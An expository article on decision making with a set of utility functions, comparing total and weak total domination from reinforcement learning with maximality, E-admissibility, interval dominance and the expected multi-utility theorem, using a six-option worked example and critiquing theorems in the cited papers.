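# Choosing with a set of utility functions: total domination, maximality and E-admissibility

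## Decisions with several utility functions instead of one

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options whose results may be uncertain. In the standard account the agent has one utility function, a rule u that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An option with uncertain results is a lottery p: it gives each outcome x some probability p(x). The agent compares lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities with the probabilities as weights:

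E_p[u] = Σ p(x) · u(x)

The best option is the one with the highest value.

Some decision makers have no single utility function to put into this formula. A person may find no way to rank a career in law against one in music. A household robot may not know how its owner weighs speed against breakages, and the members of a committee may want different things. Such decision makers instead have a utility set, which contains all the utility functions they have not ruled out. It is then often impossible to name a best option, but some options may still be bad enough to discard. Researchers have proposed several relations for identifying them. Total domination and weak total domination come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Maximality and E-admissibility are older and come from work on incomplete preferences and on imprecise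 probability, the study of beliefs too imprecise to represent with one probability distribution.

### Six options and two functions

Suppose an agent must take one of six options and its utility set holds two functions, u1 and u2. The options have these expected utilities:

| Option | Under u1 | Under u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | -2 | -1 |
| F | 4 | 1 |

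In reinforcement learning, the options are usually policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation it may meet. A reward function assigns a number to every step. The return of a run is the sum of these rewards, normally with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, for some γ between 0 and 1. A policy's expected return is the average return over the runs it may produce, and it plays the role of expected utility. An agent with two candidate reward functions therefore has two expected returns for every policy. For example, A could be a policy with an expected return of 12 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

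One can average the columns of such a table or its rows, and the two are easily confused. A blend is a weighted average of the utility functions, which are the columns. With weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, A has utility 12w and B has utility 12(1 − w), so at equal weights each has 6. With a randomised option, the agent picks among other options, which are the rows, with fixed probabilities. A fair coin toss between A and B has expected utility 6 under u1 and 6 under u2. The blend turns the two columns into one and produces a full ranking, while the coin toss adds a seventh row, (6, 6), and leaves both columns in place.

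### What is left without completeness

The usual argument for a single utility function is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function. One of these axioms is completeness, which means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.

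Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether the idealisation in the completeness axiom is appropriate, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) quote them in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without the axiom, a parallel to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. In a passage reproduced in Lederman (2023), *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but that completeness was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its treatment of preference, notes that everyday choice often doesn't require completeness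 either, since someone who is sure which of five things is best need not rank the other four.

Without completeness, the relation "at least as good as" is still reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if p is at least as good as q and q as r, then p is as r), which makes it a preorder. For any two options, either the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. If the agent compares A and B using only the two columns of the table, they are incomparable, because A is better under u1 and B under u2.

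Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Philosophers tell them apart by slightly improving one option. If the two options were equally good, any improvement to one, however small, would make it better than the other. If A is improved to A+, with utilities (12.5, 0.5), it is better than A under both functions. But under u2 B has utility 12 and A+ has only 0.5, so A+ is not better than B, which means that A and B were not equally good.

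The best-known case is Joseph Raz's, about a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and improving the legal career slightly would not make it seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa.

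Not everyone accepts that the small-improvement argument establishes incomparability. Some philosophers hold that the careers do have a ranking and that the chooser knows too little to see it. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. On their view, "at least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and it may be indeterminate whether one career is better or the two are equal. Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they are still comparable, because they stand in a fourth relation, parity. These views disagree about what the functions in a utility set stand for, but this matters less for choosing with the set. On all of them, a small improvement can leave the chooser as stuck as before, and a set of functions is a fair model of that.

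### Where a utility set comes from

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lists three situations in which completeness may be inappropriate: we have only partial information about the decision maker's preferences, the decision maker has limited powers of discrimination, or many decision makers are involved and may disagree. These match the robot, the career choice and the committee fairly well.

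The mathematics can be identical in all three cases, but the functions mean different things. When an agent cannot rank some outcomes, no member of the set is the true one, and further evidence need not shrink the set. When the reward is unknown, exactly one member may be right, but the agent lacks the information to identify it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an AI assistant in this position, which must learn utility functions that only its user knows. If an agent had trustworthy probabilities for the candidates, it could use them as weights to combine the functions into one and maximise that, so the utility set is for agents without such weights. With several people, each function belongs to one of them. Choosing weights then means judging how much each person's interests should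 count, which facts about the world will not settle.

A utility set also differs from a set of probabilities, which is more common in statistics. With a set of probabilities, the decision maker is sure how good each outcome is but unsure how likely it is, and so combines one utility function with several probability distributions. The resulting table can look exactly like the one above. For example, A might be an investment worth 12 if one economic forecast is right and 0 if another is, with B the reverse. But both columns of that table are in units of the same utility function, so a 12 in one can be compared with a 7 in the other. Two different utility functions have no shared unit unless somebody supplies one.

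Probabilities and utilities can both be imprecise at once. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) pairs each of r utility functions with each of s probability distributions, so every option has r × s expected utilities. One utility with many distributions, or one distribution with many utilities, is a special case. Nau also considers sets that contain only some of these pairs, as when each pair describes one adviser. Such sets are harder to handle because an average of two probability–utility products, unlike an average of two utility functions, usually does not split back into one distribution and one utility. The set therefore has gaps that the standard geometric methods do not allow for. In the six-option example, the probabilities are settled and only the utilities vary.

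### The expected multi-utility theorem

So far the utility set has come first and the preferences have followed from it. The central theorem of the subject runs the other way: it starts from incomplete preferences and shows when some utility set lies behind them. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved it in 2004, and Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates and extends it. Write p ≿ q for "p is at least as good as q". The theorem gives conditions under which there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

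p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

In words, the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If there are finitely many outcomes, this holds if and only if the preferences meet three conditions:

- ≿ is a preorder, that is, reflexive and transitive.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every third lottery r and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both sides in the same proportion makes no difference.
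- Continuity: for any four lotteries, the set of weights α at which αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αr + (1 − α)s is closed. A preference that holds for weights as near as one likes to some limit also holds at the limit.

These are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with completeness taken out. Add completeness and the set shrinks, in effect, to a single function.

One can easily check that preferences of this form satisfy the conditions. The converse takes a geometric argument, which Nau uses for his version and McCarthy and colleagues use for theirs. Independence implies that whether p ≿ q depends only on the difference p − q, which lists how much each outcome's probability changes when the agent moves from q to p. A change is acceptable if it leaves the agent at least as well off. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable changes are also acceptable, so these changes form a convex cone, and continuity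 makes the cone closed. For any change outside the cone, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and that change on the other. The direction perpendicular to this surface is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and so defines a utility function. Under this function, no acceptable change lowers expected utility, but the outside change does. The set U consists of one such function for every change outside the cone.

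U is not the only set that represents these preferences. Two utility sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, which contains all sums of positive multiples of the functions in the set, with any constant added, and all limits of these sums. So {u1, u2} represents the same preferences as {u1, u2, ½u1 + ½u2}, because an option at least as good under u1 and u2 is at least as good under any blend of them. The same is true of {10·u1, u2 + 3}. The preferences therefore don't determine whether A's 12 under u1 is larger than C's 7 under u2, and any criterion that compares those two numbers, as total domination does, needs a common scale from another source.

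Aumann's original aim was more modest. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that the early literature looked for one function that agrees with the agent's preferences wherever the agent has any. Such a function is higher for p whenever p is strictly better than q, and equal whenever the agent is indifferent. Maximising it always leads to an option that no other available option beats. The equal blend of u1 and u2 is such a function in the six-option example. But it gives both A and B a value of 6, and the agent is not indifferent between them, so the agent's preferences cannot be recovered from it. Aumann also withdrew one of his paper's theorems, which was false as stated, in a 1964 correction with the same title, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences,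 or under a stronger continuity assumption.

The later theorem also depends on the form of continuity when there are infinitely many outcomes. Leonetti shows that a suitable form of continuity is enough for countably many outcomes, but that for uncountably many there are always preferences that satisfy the same three conditions and cannot be represented by a set of utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had covered a large class of uncountable cases, but with a stronger continuity condition. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, instead weaken the axioms to reflexivity and independence and still obtain a representation. In Leonetti's version of it, p ≿ q when every set in a family of utility sets contains at least one function under which p does at least as well as q. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives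 a family of utility functions for incomplete preferences in a quantum setting.

The theorem's notion of strict preference is a little awkward. If one option has utilities (5, 3) under u1 and u2 and another has (5, 2), the agent strictly prefers the first, because it is at least as good under both functions and the second is not. But the two tie under u1, so someone who maximised u1 alone might pick the worse option.

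Evren avoids this with different axioms. He requires strict preferences to survive small changes: if p is strictly better than q, so is every lottery close enough to p. The pair just mentioned violates this requirement, because lowering the 5 in the first option to 4.99 makes the two incomparable. Under Evren's axioms there is a compact set of functions (roughly, closed and bounded when outcomes are few) that all respect every strict preference. However, preferences that include some strict preference and some incomparability cannot satisfy both his axioms and those of 2004.

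Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, keeps the 2004 framework and proves that one can always choose the set so that each member respects strict preference. In the example, w = u1 + u2 respects every strict preference, so one can replace each function u in the set with all the functions u + εw for ε > 0. These functions break the tie between (5, 3) and (5, 2) by ranking (5, 3) higher. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, they add no new comparisons between options like A and B. But the new set contains functions arbitrarily close to u1 without containing u1 itself, so it lacks compactness, the property Evren wanted.

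### The cost of independence

Every representation by expected utilities over a utility set implies independence, which Lederman thinks is too much to accept when preferences are incomplete. He imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Gaining four apples for two oranges, (4, −2), is incomparable with the status quo, (0, 0), and so is the opposite trade, (−2, 4). Suppose the consumer is offered a fair coin toss between the two trades, which on average brings one apple and one orange. If the utility set consists of "number of apples" and "number of oranges", the toss has higher expected utility than the status quo under both functions, so the consumer should strictly prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the consumer ends up with a trade they do not prefer to the status quo.

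This violates Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, on which one lottery is strictly better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is strictly better than some possible outcome of the second. The principle is hardly controversial when preferences are complete, but it conflicts with independence when they are incomplete. Lederman shows that the conflict persists if the consumer is averse to risk or values each extra apple less than the last, so it does not depend on simple averaging. He keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence, and proves that a theory of this kind is consistent.

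In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related conflict as a reason to doubt that values are ever incomparable. The conflict is between a weak form of Negative Dominance and the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people a clearly better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. Given some plausible background assumptions, these two principles are inconsistent if some values are incomparable. A defender of incomparability can respond by rejecting one of the principles.

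The strength of the objection seems to depend on where the set of utility functions came from. Suppose that one of the two functions is right and the consumer's robot does not know which. If only apples count, (4, −2) is better than the status quo, and if only oranges count, (−2, 4) is better. Each function alone satisfies Negative Dominance, and the toss has the higher expected utility under both, so the robot has a good reason to accept it. If the consumer has no exchange rate between apples and oranges to discover, the robot lacks that reason, and someone who wants to keep independence has to accept that a gamble can be better than the status quo even though none of its prizes is.

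## Total and weak total domination: when one policy's worst case beats another's best case

The expected multi-utility theorem compares two options under one utility function at a time. Total domination is more demanding. One option totally dominates another if its lowest expected utility over the utility set is above the other's highest, even when the two values come from different utility functions. In the six-option example, C has utilities 4 and 7, and E has −2 and −1. C totally dominates E because C's lowest utility, 4, is above E's highest, −1.

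### Definitions from reinforcement learning

The term comes from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They study how to train an agent when the developer has left parts of its environment open. The developer of a navigation task might specify that there are obstacles but not where they stand. Each setting θ of the open parameters gives a complete environment, and a policy π has some utility U_θ(π) in it. A policy π_B totally dominates π_A if, for every pair of settings θ and θ′,

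U_θ(π_A) < U_θ′(π_B).

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried the definition over from environments to reward functions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, so Zhou and Li keep a set R of candidates and train a policy to do well under all of them. In their version, π₂ totally dominates π₁ if, for every pair of reward functions r₁ and r₂ in R,

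U_r₁(π₁) < U_r₂(π₂).

R is a utility set, and the environments of Dennis and colleagues can fill the same role, with one table column per environment. Both papers define weak total domination by replacing < with ≤.

In the papers that define these terms, the inequalities are more reliable than the wording around them, which is sometimes inaccurate. After giving their definition, Zhou and Li describe the losing policy as the dominating one. Dennis and colleagues describe weak total domination as requiring one policy's best case to equal the other's worst case, but their formula also allows the best case to be lower.

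The inequality must hold for every pair of functions, and the two sides may use different functions, so comparing C and E involves four inequalities: −2 < 4, −2 < 7, −1 < 4 and −1 < 7. Two of them use the same function on both sides, so an option can totally dominate another only if it is better under every function. If E's best case is below C's worst, −1 < 4, the other three inequalities also hold, so total domination depends only on those two numbers.

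This shortcut needs care with infinite sets of utility functions. Suppose one option's utilities come ever closer to 1 without reaching it, while another option has utility 1 under every function. Every pair then satisfies the strict inequality, but there is no gap between the two ranges. Zhou and Li also define total domination as a gap between the ranges, which is slightly stronger in such cases. With finitely many functions, the two versions are equivalent.

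If the utility set has only one member, each option's range is a single point, and total domination just means having higher expected utility. Adding functions can widen the ranges but not narrow them, so a larger set may undo a case of total domination but cannot create one. Adding a blend of u1 and u2 makes no difference, because an option's utility under the blend lies between its utilities under u1 and u2.

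### The same relation in imprecise probability

Researchers on imprecise probability call total domination "interval dominance". Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, defines it for a decision maker with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Each decision has a lowest and a highest expected utility over the set, and one decision dominates another if its lowest is greater than the other's highest. Zhou and Li's definition is the same, but with reward functions in place of the distributions. For the relation, Troffaes cites Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini, who discussed it in a 2003 paper on diagnosing dementia from incomplete data.

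One can also read the relation in terms of prices. In this literature, an option's lowest expected utility is the upper limit on what the decision maker will pay for it, and its highest is the lower limit on what they will sell it for. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) points out that when interval dominance rules an option out, there is some price at which the decision maker would both sell that option and buy another. In the six-option example, they would sell E for 2 units of utility and buy C for 2.

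The idea is usually traced to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. *Rational Belief* (Kyburg 1983) bases probabilities on known frequencies and represents them as intervals. *In Defence of Intervals* (Kyburg 1988) argues that a representation of uncertainty is useful only if it constrains decisions, so that even an uncertain agent can ordinarily reject some actions. Kyburg imagines a ticket that pays $1 if a certain ball is red, when the probability of red is between 0.6 and 0.7. It would be irrational to buy the ticket for more than 70 cents or sell it for less than 60, but he finds no ground for criticizing prices in between.

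Interval dominance gives the same limits. Buying the ticket for 75 cents has an expected gain between −15 and −5 cents, while declining has a gain of exactly 0, so declining dominates. At 65 cents the expected gain runs from −5 to +5 cents, and neither choice dominates. At exactly 70 cents it runs from −10 to 0, so declining dominates only weakly. Kyburg's rule forbids paying more than 70 cents but does not forbid paying exactly 70, so it matches strict dominance.

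Other authors define dominance differently. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules for a related theory of uncertainty, defines "strong dominance or interval dominance" with "at least as high as", which makes it weak total domination under an older name.

### A single threshold

Some option totally dominates p exactly when p's best case is below the maximin value, which is the highest worst case among the available options. With six options, this test avoids checking the definition for all 30 ordered pairs.

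An option p is totally dominated exactly when its best case is below the maximin value. If q totally dominates p, then p's best case is below q's worst case, which is no higher than the maximin value. Conversely, if p's best case is below the maximin value, then the option whose worst case equals that value totally dominates p. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) write interval dominance in this form in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*.

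| Option | Worst case | Best case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | survives |
| B | 0 | 12 | survives |
| C | 4 | 7 | survives |
| D | 3 | 5 | survives |
| E | -2 | -1 | out |
| F | 1 | 4 | out only under the weak relation |

C has the highest worst case, so the maximin value is 4. E's best case is −1, so C totally dominates it. F's best case is exactly 4, so C weakly totally dominates it but does not totally dominate it. D's best case is 5, so no policy dominates it under either relation.

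Weak total domination rules out an option if its best case is at or below the maximin value, not only if it is below. The exception is an option that has the same utility under every function. Its best case may equal the maximin value only because its own worst case is that value. In that case, it is ruled out only if another option has an equally high worst case.

An option survives total domination exactly when its range contains the maximin value, because no option's worst case is above that value. Here the maximin value is 4, and the ranges of A, B, C, D and F all contain it. The option with the highest worst case always survives, so at least one option is always left. The option with the highest best case also always survives, as Nakharutai and colleagues note. Zhou and Li prove a related result, that the ranges of the policies left after weak total domination all share an interval.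 For A, B, C and D, that interval runs from 4 to 5.

The threshold depends on which other options are available. If the agent may randomise, the maximin value rises from 4 to 6, the utility of a fair coin toss between A and B under both functions. It cannot rise further, because no option's two utilities add up to more than 12, so no randomised option can have a utility above 6 under both. The new threshold rules out D, whose best case is 5, and F, but not C, whose best case is 7.

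In an example from Troffaes, a decision maker chooses among six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One gamble pays 2.35 however the coin lands, and this is the maximin value. Another pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails. Its expected payoff is at most 2.30, reached when the probability of heads is 28%, so the first gamble totally dominates it. The other four survive, including one that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, whose expected payoff ranges from about 0.93 to 2.78.

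### Why two weak steps make a total one

Weak total domination has an unusual property. If π₂ weakly totally dominates π₁, and π₃ weakly totally dominates π₂, one would expect π₃ to weakly totally dominate π₁. Zhou and Li prove, as their Lemma 7, that π₃ *totally* dominates π₁. The argument is a chain:

best case of π₁ ≤ worst case of π₂ < best case of π₂ ≤ worst case of π₃.

The strict inequality in the middle depends only on π₂, whose best case is above its worst whenever its utility varies over the set. This gap separates the two outer policies. Suppose the agent also had an option G with utilities (0, 1). G's best case equals F's worst case, and F's best case equals C's worst case, so F's domination of G and C's domination of F are both only weak. But F's utilities range from 1 to 4, so C's worst case is 3 above G's best.

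Zhou and Li therefore assume that no policy has the same utility under every reward function. Without the assumption the lemma fails. Take three policies with these utilities under two reward functions:

- X has (0, 1).
- Y has (1, 1).
- Z has (1, 2).

Y's best and worst cases are both 1. X's best case is also 1, so Y weakly totally dominates X. Z's worst case is also 1, so Z weakly totally dominates both Y and X. If Y's best case were higher than its worst, and Z still weakly totally dominated Y and Y still weakly totally dominated X, then Z's worst case would be higher than X's best and Z would totally dominate X.

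A constant policy also weakly totally dominates itself, because its best case equals its worst case. Zhou and Li introduce their assumption to rule this out.

The assumption can matter, because any option with a guaranteed payoff breaks it, including the 2.35 gamble in Troffaes's example and the coin toss between A and B. With two reward functions, randomising often produces a constant policy. If one policy scores higher under r₁ than under r₂, and another does the reverse, then some mixture of the two scores the same under both. This is because the difference between the mixture's two scores changes sign as probability shifts from one policy to the other, so it must be zero at some point. Zhou and Li allow policies that choose actions at random, so it would be hard to rule out constant policies if R had only two members. With many reward functions, a mixture that scores the same under all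 of them would be less likely.

The lemma matters little outside their proofs. Even with constant policies, chaining two weak total dominations gives weak total domination. If either step is total domination, so is the result, whether or not the middle policy's utility varies.

### Rankings that respect total domination

Dennis and colleagues introduced total domination as a minimum requirement for ranking policies. A ranking respects total domination if it places π_B strictly above π_A whenever π_B totally dominates π_A. Their Theorem 6 is meant to show that these rankings are exactly the ones you can get from expected utility when the weights on the utility functions may differ from policy to policy.

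In the notation of utility sets, one chooses for each policy π a list of non-negative weights λ_π(u), one for each function u in the set, that sum to 1. The policy's value is

V(π) = Σ λ_π(u) · u(π),

where u(π) is the expected utility of π under u. A blend uses the same weights for every policy. Here the weights on u1 and u2 can be one thing for A and another for B.

This freedom makes sense in the paper's setting. Dennis and colleagues want a rule for choosing which environments to train in next, based on the current policy. They call this rule an environment policy, and the weights are the probabilities it gives to the environments. Domain randomisation, an existing technique, draws environments uniformly whatever the policy, and would value A at 6 in the six-option example. Minimax adversarial training, also an existing technique, picks the environment in which the current policy does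 worst, and would value A at 0. The paper's own technique approximates minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable result.

V(π) is a weighted average, so it lies between the policy's worst and best cases, and a suitable choice of weights can put it anywhere in that range. The theorem therefore reduces to whether, for a given ranking, one can pick a number from each policy's range so that the numbers follow the ranking.

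One direction is easy. If π_B totally dominates π_A, every number in π_B's range is above every number in π_A's, so any choice of weights ranks π_B higher. For the converse, Dennis and colleagues start from the lowest-ranked policy and work upwards. They give each policy a value above all those already assigned and below the best case of every higher-ranked policy. (The sentence introducing this step has "minimum" where the formula has a maximum, and the argument needs the maximum.) They argue that such a value always exists because, in a ranking that respects total domination, no policy's worst case is above the best case of a higher-ranked policy.

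But the theorem does not hold as stated, because one policy's worst case may equal the other's best case. Take X and Z again, with utilities (0, 1) and (1, 2), and a ranking that prefers X. Z doesn't totally dominate X, because its worst case only equals X's best case, so the ranking respects total domination. The theorem's other condition, that policies with the same constant outcome must tie, doesn't apply because neither outcome is constant. Yet any weights give X a value of at most 1 and Z a value of at least 1, so X can at best tie with Z, and no weights produce this ranking.

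Such ties can arise in ordinary tasks. If a task gives a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy that succeeds in every environment has a worst case of 1, which equals the best case of a policy that succeeds in only some environments. A ranking that prefers the less reliable policy therefore respects total domination, although no one would want to use it.

The theorem can be repaired with a second requirement. A ranking of finitely many policies comes from weights of this kind if and only if:

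- it places π_B strictly above π_A whenever π_B totally dominates π_A; and
- it never places π_A strictly above π_B when π_B weakly totally dominates π_A.

The second requirement is necessary because if π_A's best case is no higher than π_B's worst case, then V(π_A) cannot be higher than V(π_B).

We can show that the two requirements are enough by grouping the policies that are tied in the ranking. Any two ranges in a group overlap, because otherwise one policy would totally dominate the other and they would not be tied. Since intervals that overlap pairwise all share a common interval, so do the ranges in each group. This common interval runs from the highest worst case in the group to the lowest best case.

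If one group ranks above another, the upper end of the higher group's interval must be strictly above the lower end of the lower group's. Otherwise, some policy in the higher group would have a best case no better than the worst case of a policy in the lower group, which the second requirement rules out.

The last step is to assign each group a value, starting with the lowest group. If the lower end of a group's interval is above the lower ends of all earlier groups, the group's value is that lower end. Otherwise, its value is slightly above both the highest of those earlier lower ends and the value of the group before it. The previous step shows that the interval has room for this value. Because there are only finitely many groups, the increments can be small enough that the values never pass the next lower end. The values then rise with the ranking, and each policy's value lies in its own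 range.

The second requirement makes the original condition on constant outcomes redundant. Two policies with the same constant outcome weakly totally dominate each other, so neither may rank strictly above the other, and they tie.

### How little the requirement rules out

Dennis and colleagues call respect for total domination a very weak condition, and they know of no seriously considered approach to decisions under uncertainty that violates it. They conclude from the theorem that every reasonable way of ranking policies fits their framework. This seems right apart from the boundary cases, but the framework also fits many unreasonable rankings.

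For example, C is better than D under both functions, with 4 against 3 under u1 and 7 against 5 under u2. Putting all of C's weight on u1 gives it a value of 4, and putting all of D's weight on u2 gives it a value of 5. The resulting ranking places D above C and meets both requirements of the repaired theorem. An agent that followed this ranking would lose utility whichever of the two functions was right.

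The six options can be ranked without ties in 720 ways. Total domination requires only that E be ranked last, which leaves 120 rankings. The second requirement forbids ranking F above C, which leaves 60. D is above C in 20 of those.

D can score higher than C only because the two options may be weighted differently. If both have the same weights, w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, C's value exceeds D's by w + 2(1 − w), which is never less than 1. C also scores higher under a weaker restriction, where the agent gives every option's worst case the same weight α and its best case 1 − α, so that α measures the agent's pessimism. C is then worth 4α + 7(1 − α) and D is worth 3α + 5(1 − α), so C is higher for every α from 0 to 1.

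*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* presents a theory by Jean-Yves Jaffray in which the degree of pessimism may depend on how good the worst and best outcomes are. This leaves more freedom than a fixed degree of pessimism and comes close to allowing separate weights for each policy. But one of Jaffray's axioms requires an option to rank at least as high as another if its worst and best outcomes are both at least as good. C's worst case of 4 is above D's 3, and its best case of 7 is above D's 5, so under this axiom D cannot rank above C.

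However, adding Jaffray's axiom to the theorem would go too far in other cases. An option with utilities (1, 13) has a higher worst case and a higher best case than A, which has (12, 0), so the axiom would rank it at least as high as A, even though A is better by 11 under u1. Jaffray justified the axiom for an agent that knows only which outcomes each option might have. An agent with a utility set also knows which of A's utilities goes with which of the other option's.

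Total domination ignores the same information, and the review criticises it for this. One option's worst case and another's best case can come from different probability distributions, so the set of surviving options is "arguably too large". In the review's example, four investments have expected utilities of 29.0 to 35.6, 30.2 to 54.8, 2.8 to 49.7, and 22.3 to 49.3. The highest worst case, or maximin value, is 30.2, and every investment has a best case above it, so all four survive. Yet the second investment has a higher expected utility than the third and fourth under every distribution in the set.

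## Total domination depends on a common scale for the utility functions

In the six-option example, total domination rules out E because C's 4 under u1 is above E's −1 under u2. This comparison assumes that the two functions have a common scale, with the same zero and the same unit. Preferences alone do not provide one. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so 50 °F is colder than 20 °C even though 50 is the larger number.

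Total domination comes from settings with a single utility function and several probability distributions or environments. The problem does not arise there, because every number in the table comes from the same function. Adding 20 to that function adds 20 to every entry, and multiplying it by 10 multiplies every entry by 10. In both cases, if one option's worst case was above another's best case, it still is.

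In Zhou and Li's version, each reward function can have its own zero and unit. They write that a totally dominating policy can be regarded as "unconditionally better". This is true on any scale, but after a change of scale, a policy that is better than another may no longer totally dominate it.

### Changing the zero or the unit of u2

Suppose someone adds 20 to every value of u2, or multiplies every value by 10. Neither change affects the preferences that u2 represents.

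| Option | u1 | u2 | u2 + 20 | 10 × u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 32 | 120 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 27 | 70 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| E | -2 | -1 | 19 | -10 |
| F | 4 | 1 | 21 | 10 |

With u1 and u2 + 20, the highest worst case is A's 12. E's best case is 19 and every other option's is at least that high, so total domination no longer rules out any option, even though E is still the worst under both functions. Strict dominance is unchanged, because it compares E's 19 only with the other options' values under u2 + 20, and the added 20s cancel. An agent that follows maximin, the rule of picking the option with the highest worst case, would switch from C to A.

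Multiplying the original u2 by 10 leaves E totally dominated, but F's best case rises from 4 to 10, so C no longer weakly totally dominates F. The multiplication also changes the choice under minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option under any of the utility functions is smallest. With the original functions, C falls short by 8 and 5, and B by 12 and 0, so the choice is C. After the multiplication, C falls short by 8 and 50, while B still falls short by 12 and 0, so the choice is B. The choice is B for any multiplier above 2.4 and A for any multiplier below 2/3. Adding a constant to u2 has no effect on minimax regret, because it raises every option's utility equally.

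| Criterion | New zero for one function | New unit for one function |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and Pareto dominance, maximality | no effect | no effect |
| E-admissibility, with u1 and u2 or all their blends | no effect | no effect |
| E-admissibility, with only some blends | no effect | can change |
| Minimax regret | no effect | can change |
| Maximin | can change | can change |
| Total and weak total domination | can change | can change |

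If a criterion has "no effect" in both columns, changing the zero and unit together doesn't affect it either. Giving every function the same new zero and the same new unit affects none of the criteria.

A weight on u1 is meaningful only once both utility functions have units. Suppose the agent considers only blends with a weight w between 0.6 and 0.8 on u1. A has utility 12w and B has 12(1 − w), so A is the only E-admissible option. Multiplying u2 by 10 before blending raises B's utility to 120(1 − w), which is at least 24, while A's is at most 9.6. B is then the only E-admissible option. The multiplication also reverses strict dominance over this restricted set, so that B strictly dominates A.

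Multiplying u2 by 10 makes no difference if the agent considers all blends. Every blend of u1 and 10·u2 is a positive multiple of some blend of u1 and u2 with other weights, so the same options are best.

### Strict dominance as total domination with adjustable zeros

Strict dominance and total domination differ only in how they treat the zero points. One option strictly dominates another exactly when we can choose a zero for each utility function so that the first totally dominates the second.

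Suppose p strictly dominates q, so that u(p) > u(q) for every u in the utility set. For each function, move the zero to the midpoint of the two utilities:

u′ = u − ½(u(p) + u(q)).

Then u′(p) = ½(u(p) − u(q)), which is positive, and u′(q) = −u′(p). Every value of p is now positive and every value of q is negative, so each value of p exceeds each value of q, even when they come from different functions, and p totally dominates q.

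The midpoint between the utilities of C and D is 3.5 under u1 and 6 under u2. Subtracting these midpoints gives C the utilities (0.5, 1) and D the utilities (−0.5, −1). C now totally dominates D, because C's worst case (0.5) is better than D's best case (−0.5). C does not totally dominate D in the original table.

For the converse, suppose p totally dominates q after some choice of zeros. Then p is better than q under every shifted function. Shifting a function changes the utilities of p and q by the same amount, so p is also better than q under every original function.

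The same argument with ≥ in place of > shows that p is at least as good as q under every function exactly when some choice of zeros makes p weakly totally dominate q. The first of these conditions is the relation in the expected multi-utility theorem. With infinitely many functions, the differences u(p) − u(q) may shrink towards zero, and then no choice of zeros leaves a gap between p's range of utilities and q's, which Zhou and Li's stricter wording requires. Changing the units as well creates the gap, since dividing each u′ by u(p) − u(q) puts p at ½ and q at −½ under every function.

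The zeros that give total domination depend on which two options are compared. For example, among four options with utilities (1, 11), (0, 10), (11, 1) and (10, 0), the first strictly dominates the second and the third strictly dominates the fourth. The first totally dominates the second only if the second utility function is lowered by between 9 and 11 relative to the first function. The third totally dominates the fourth only if the second function is instead raised by between 9 and 11, so no single choice of zeros works for both pairs.

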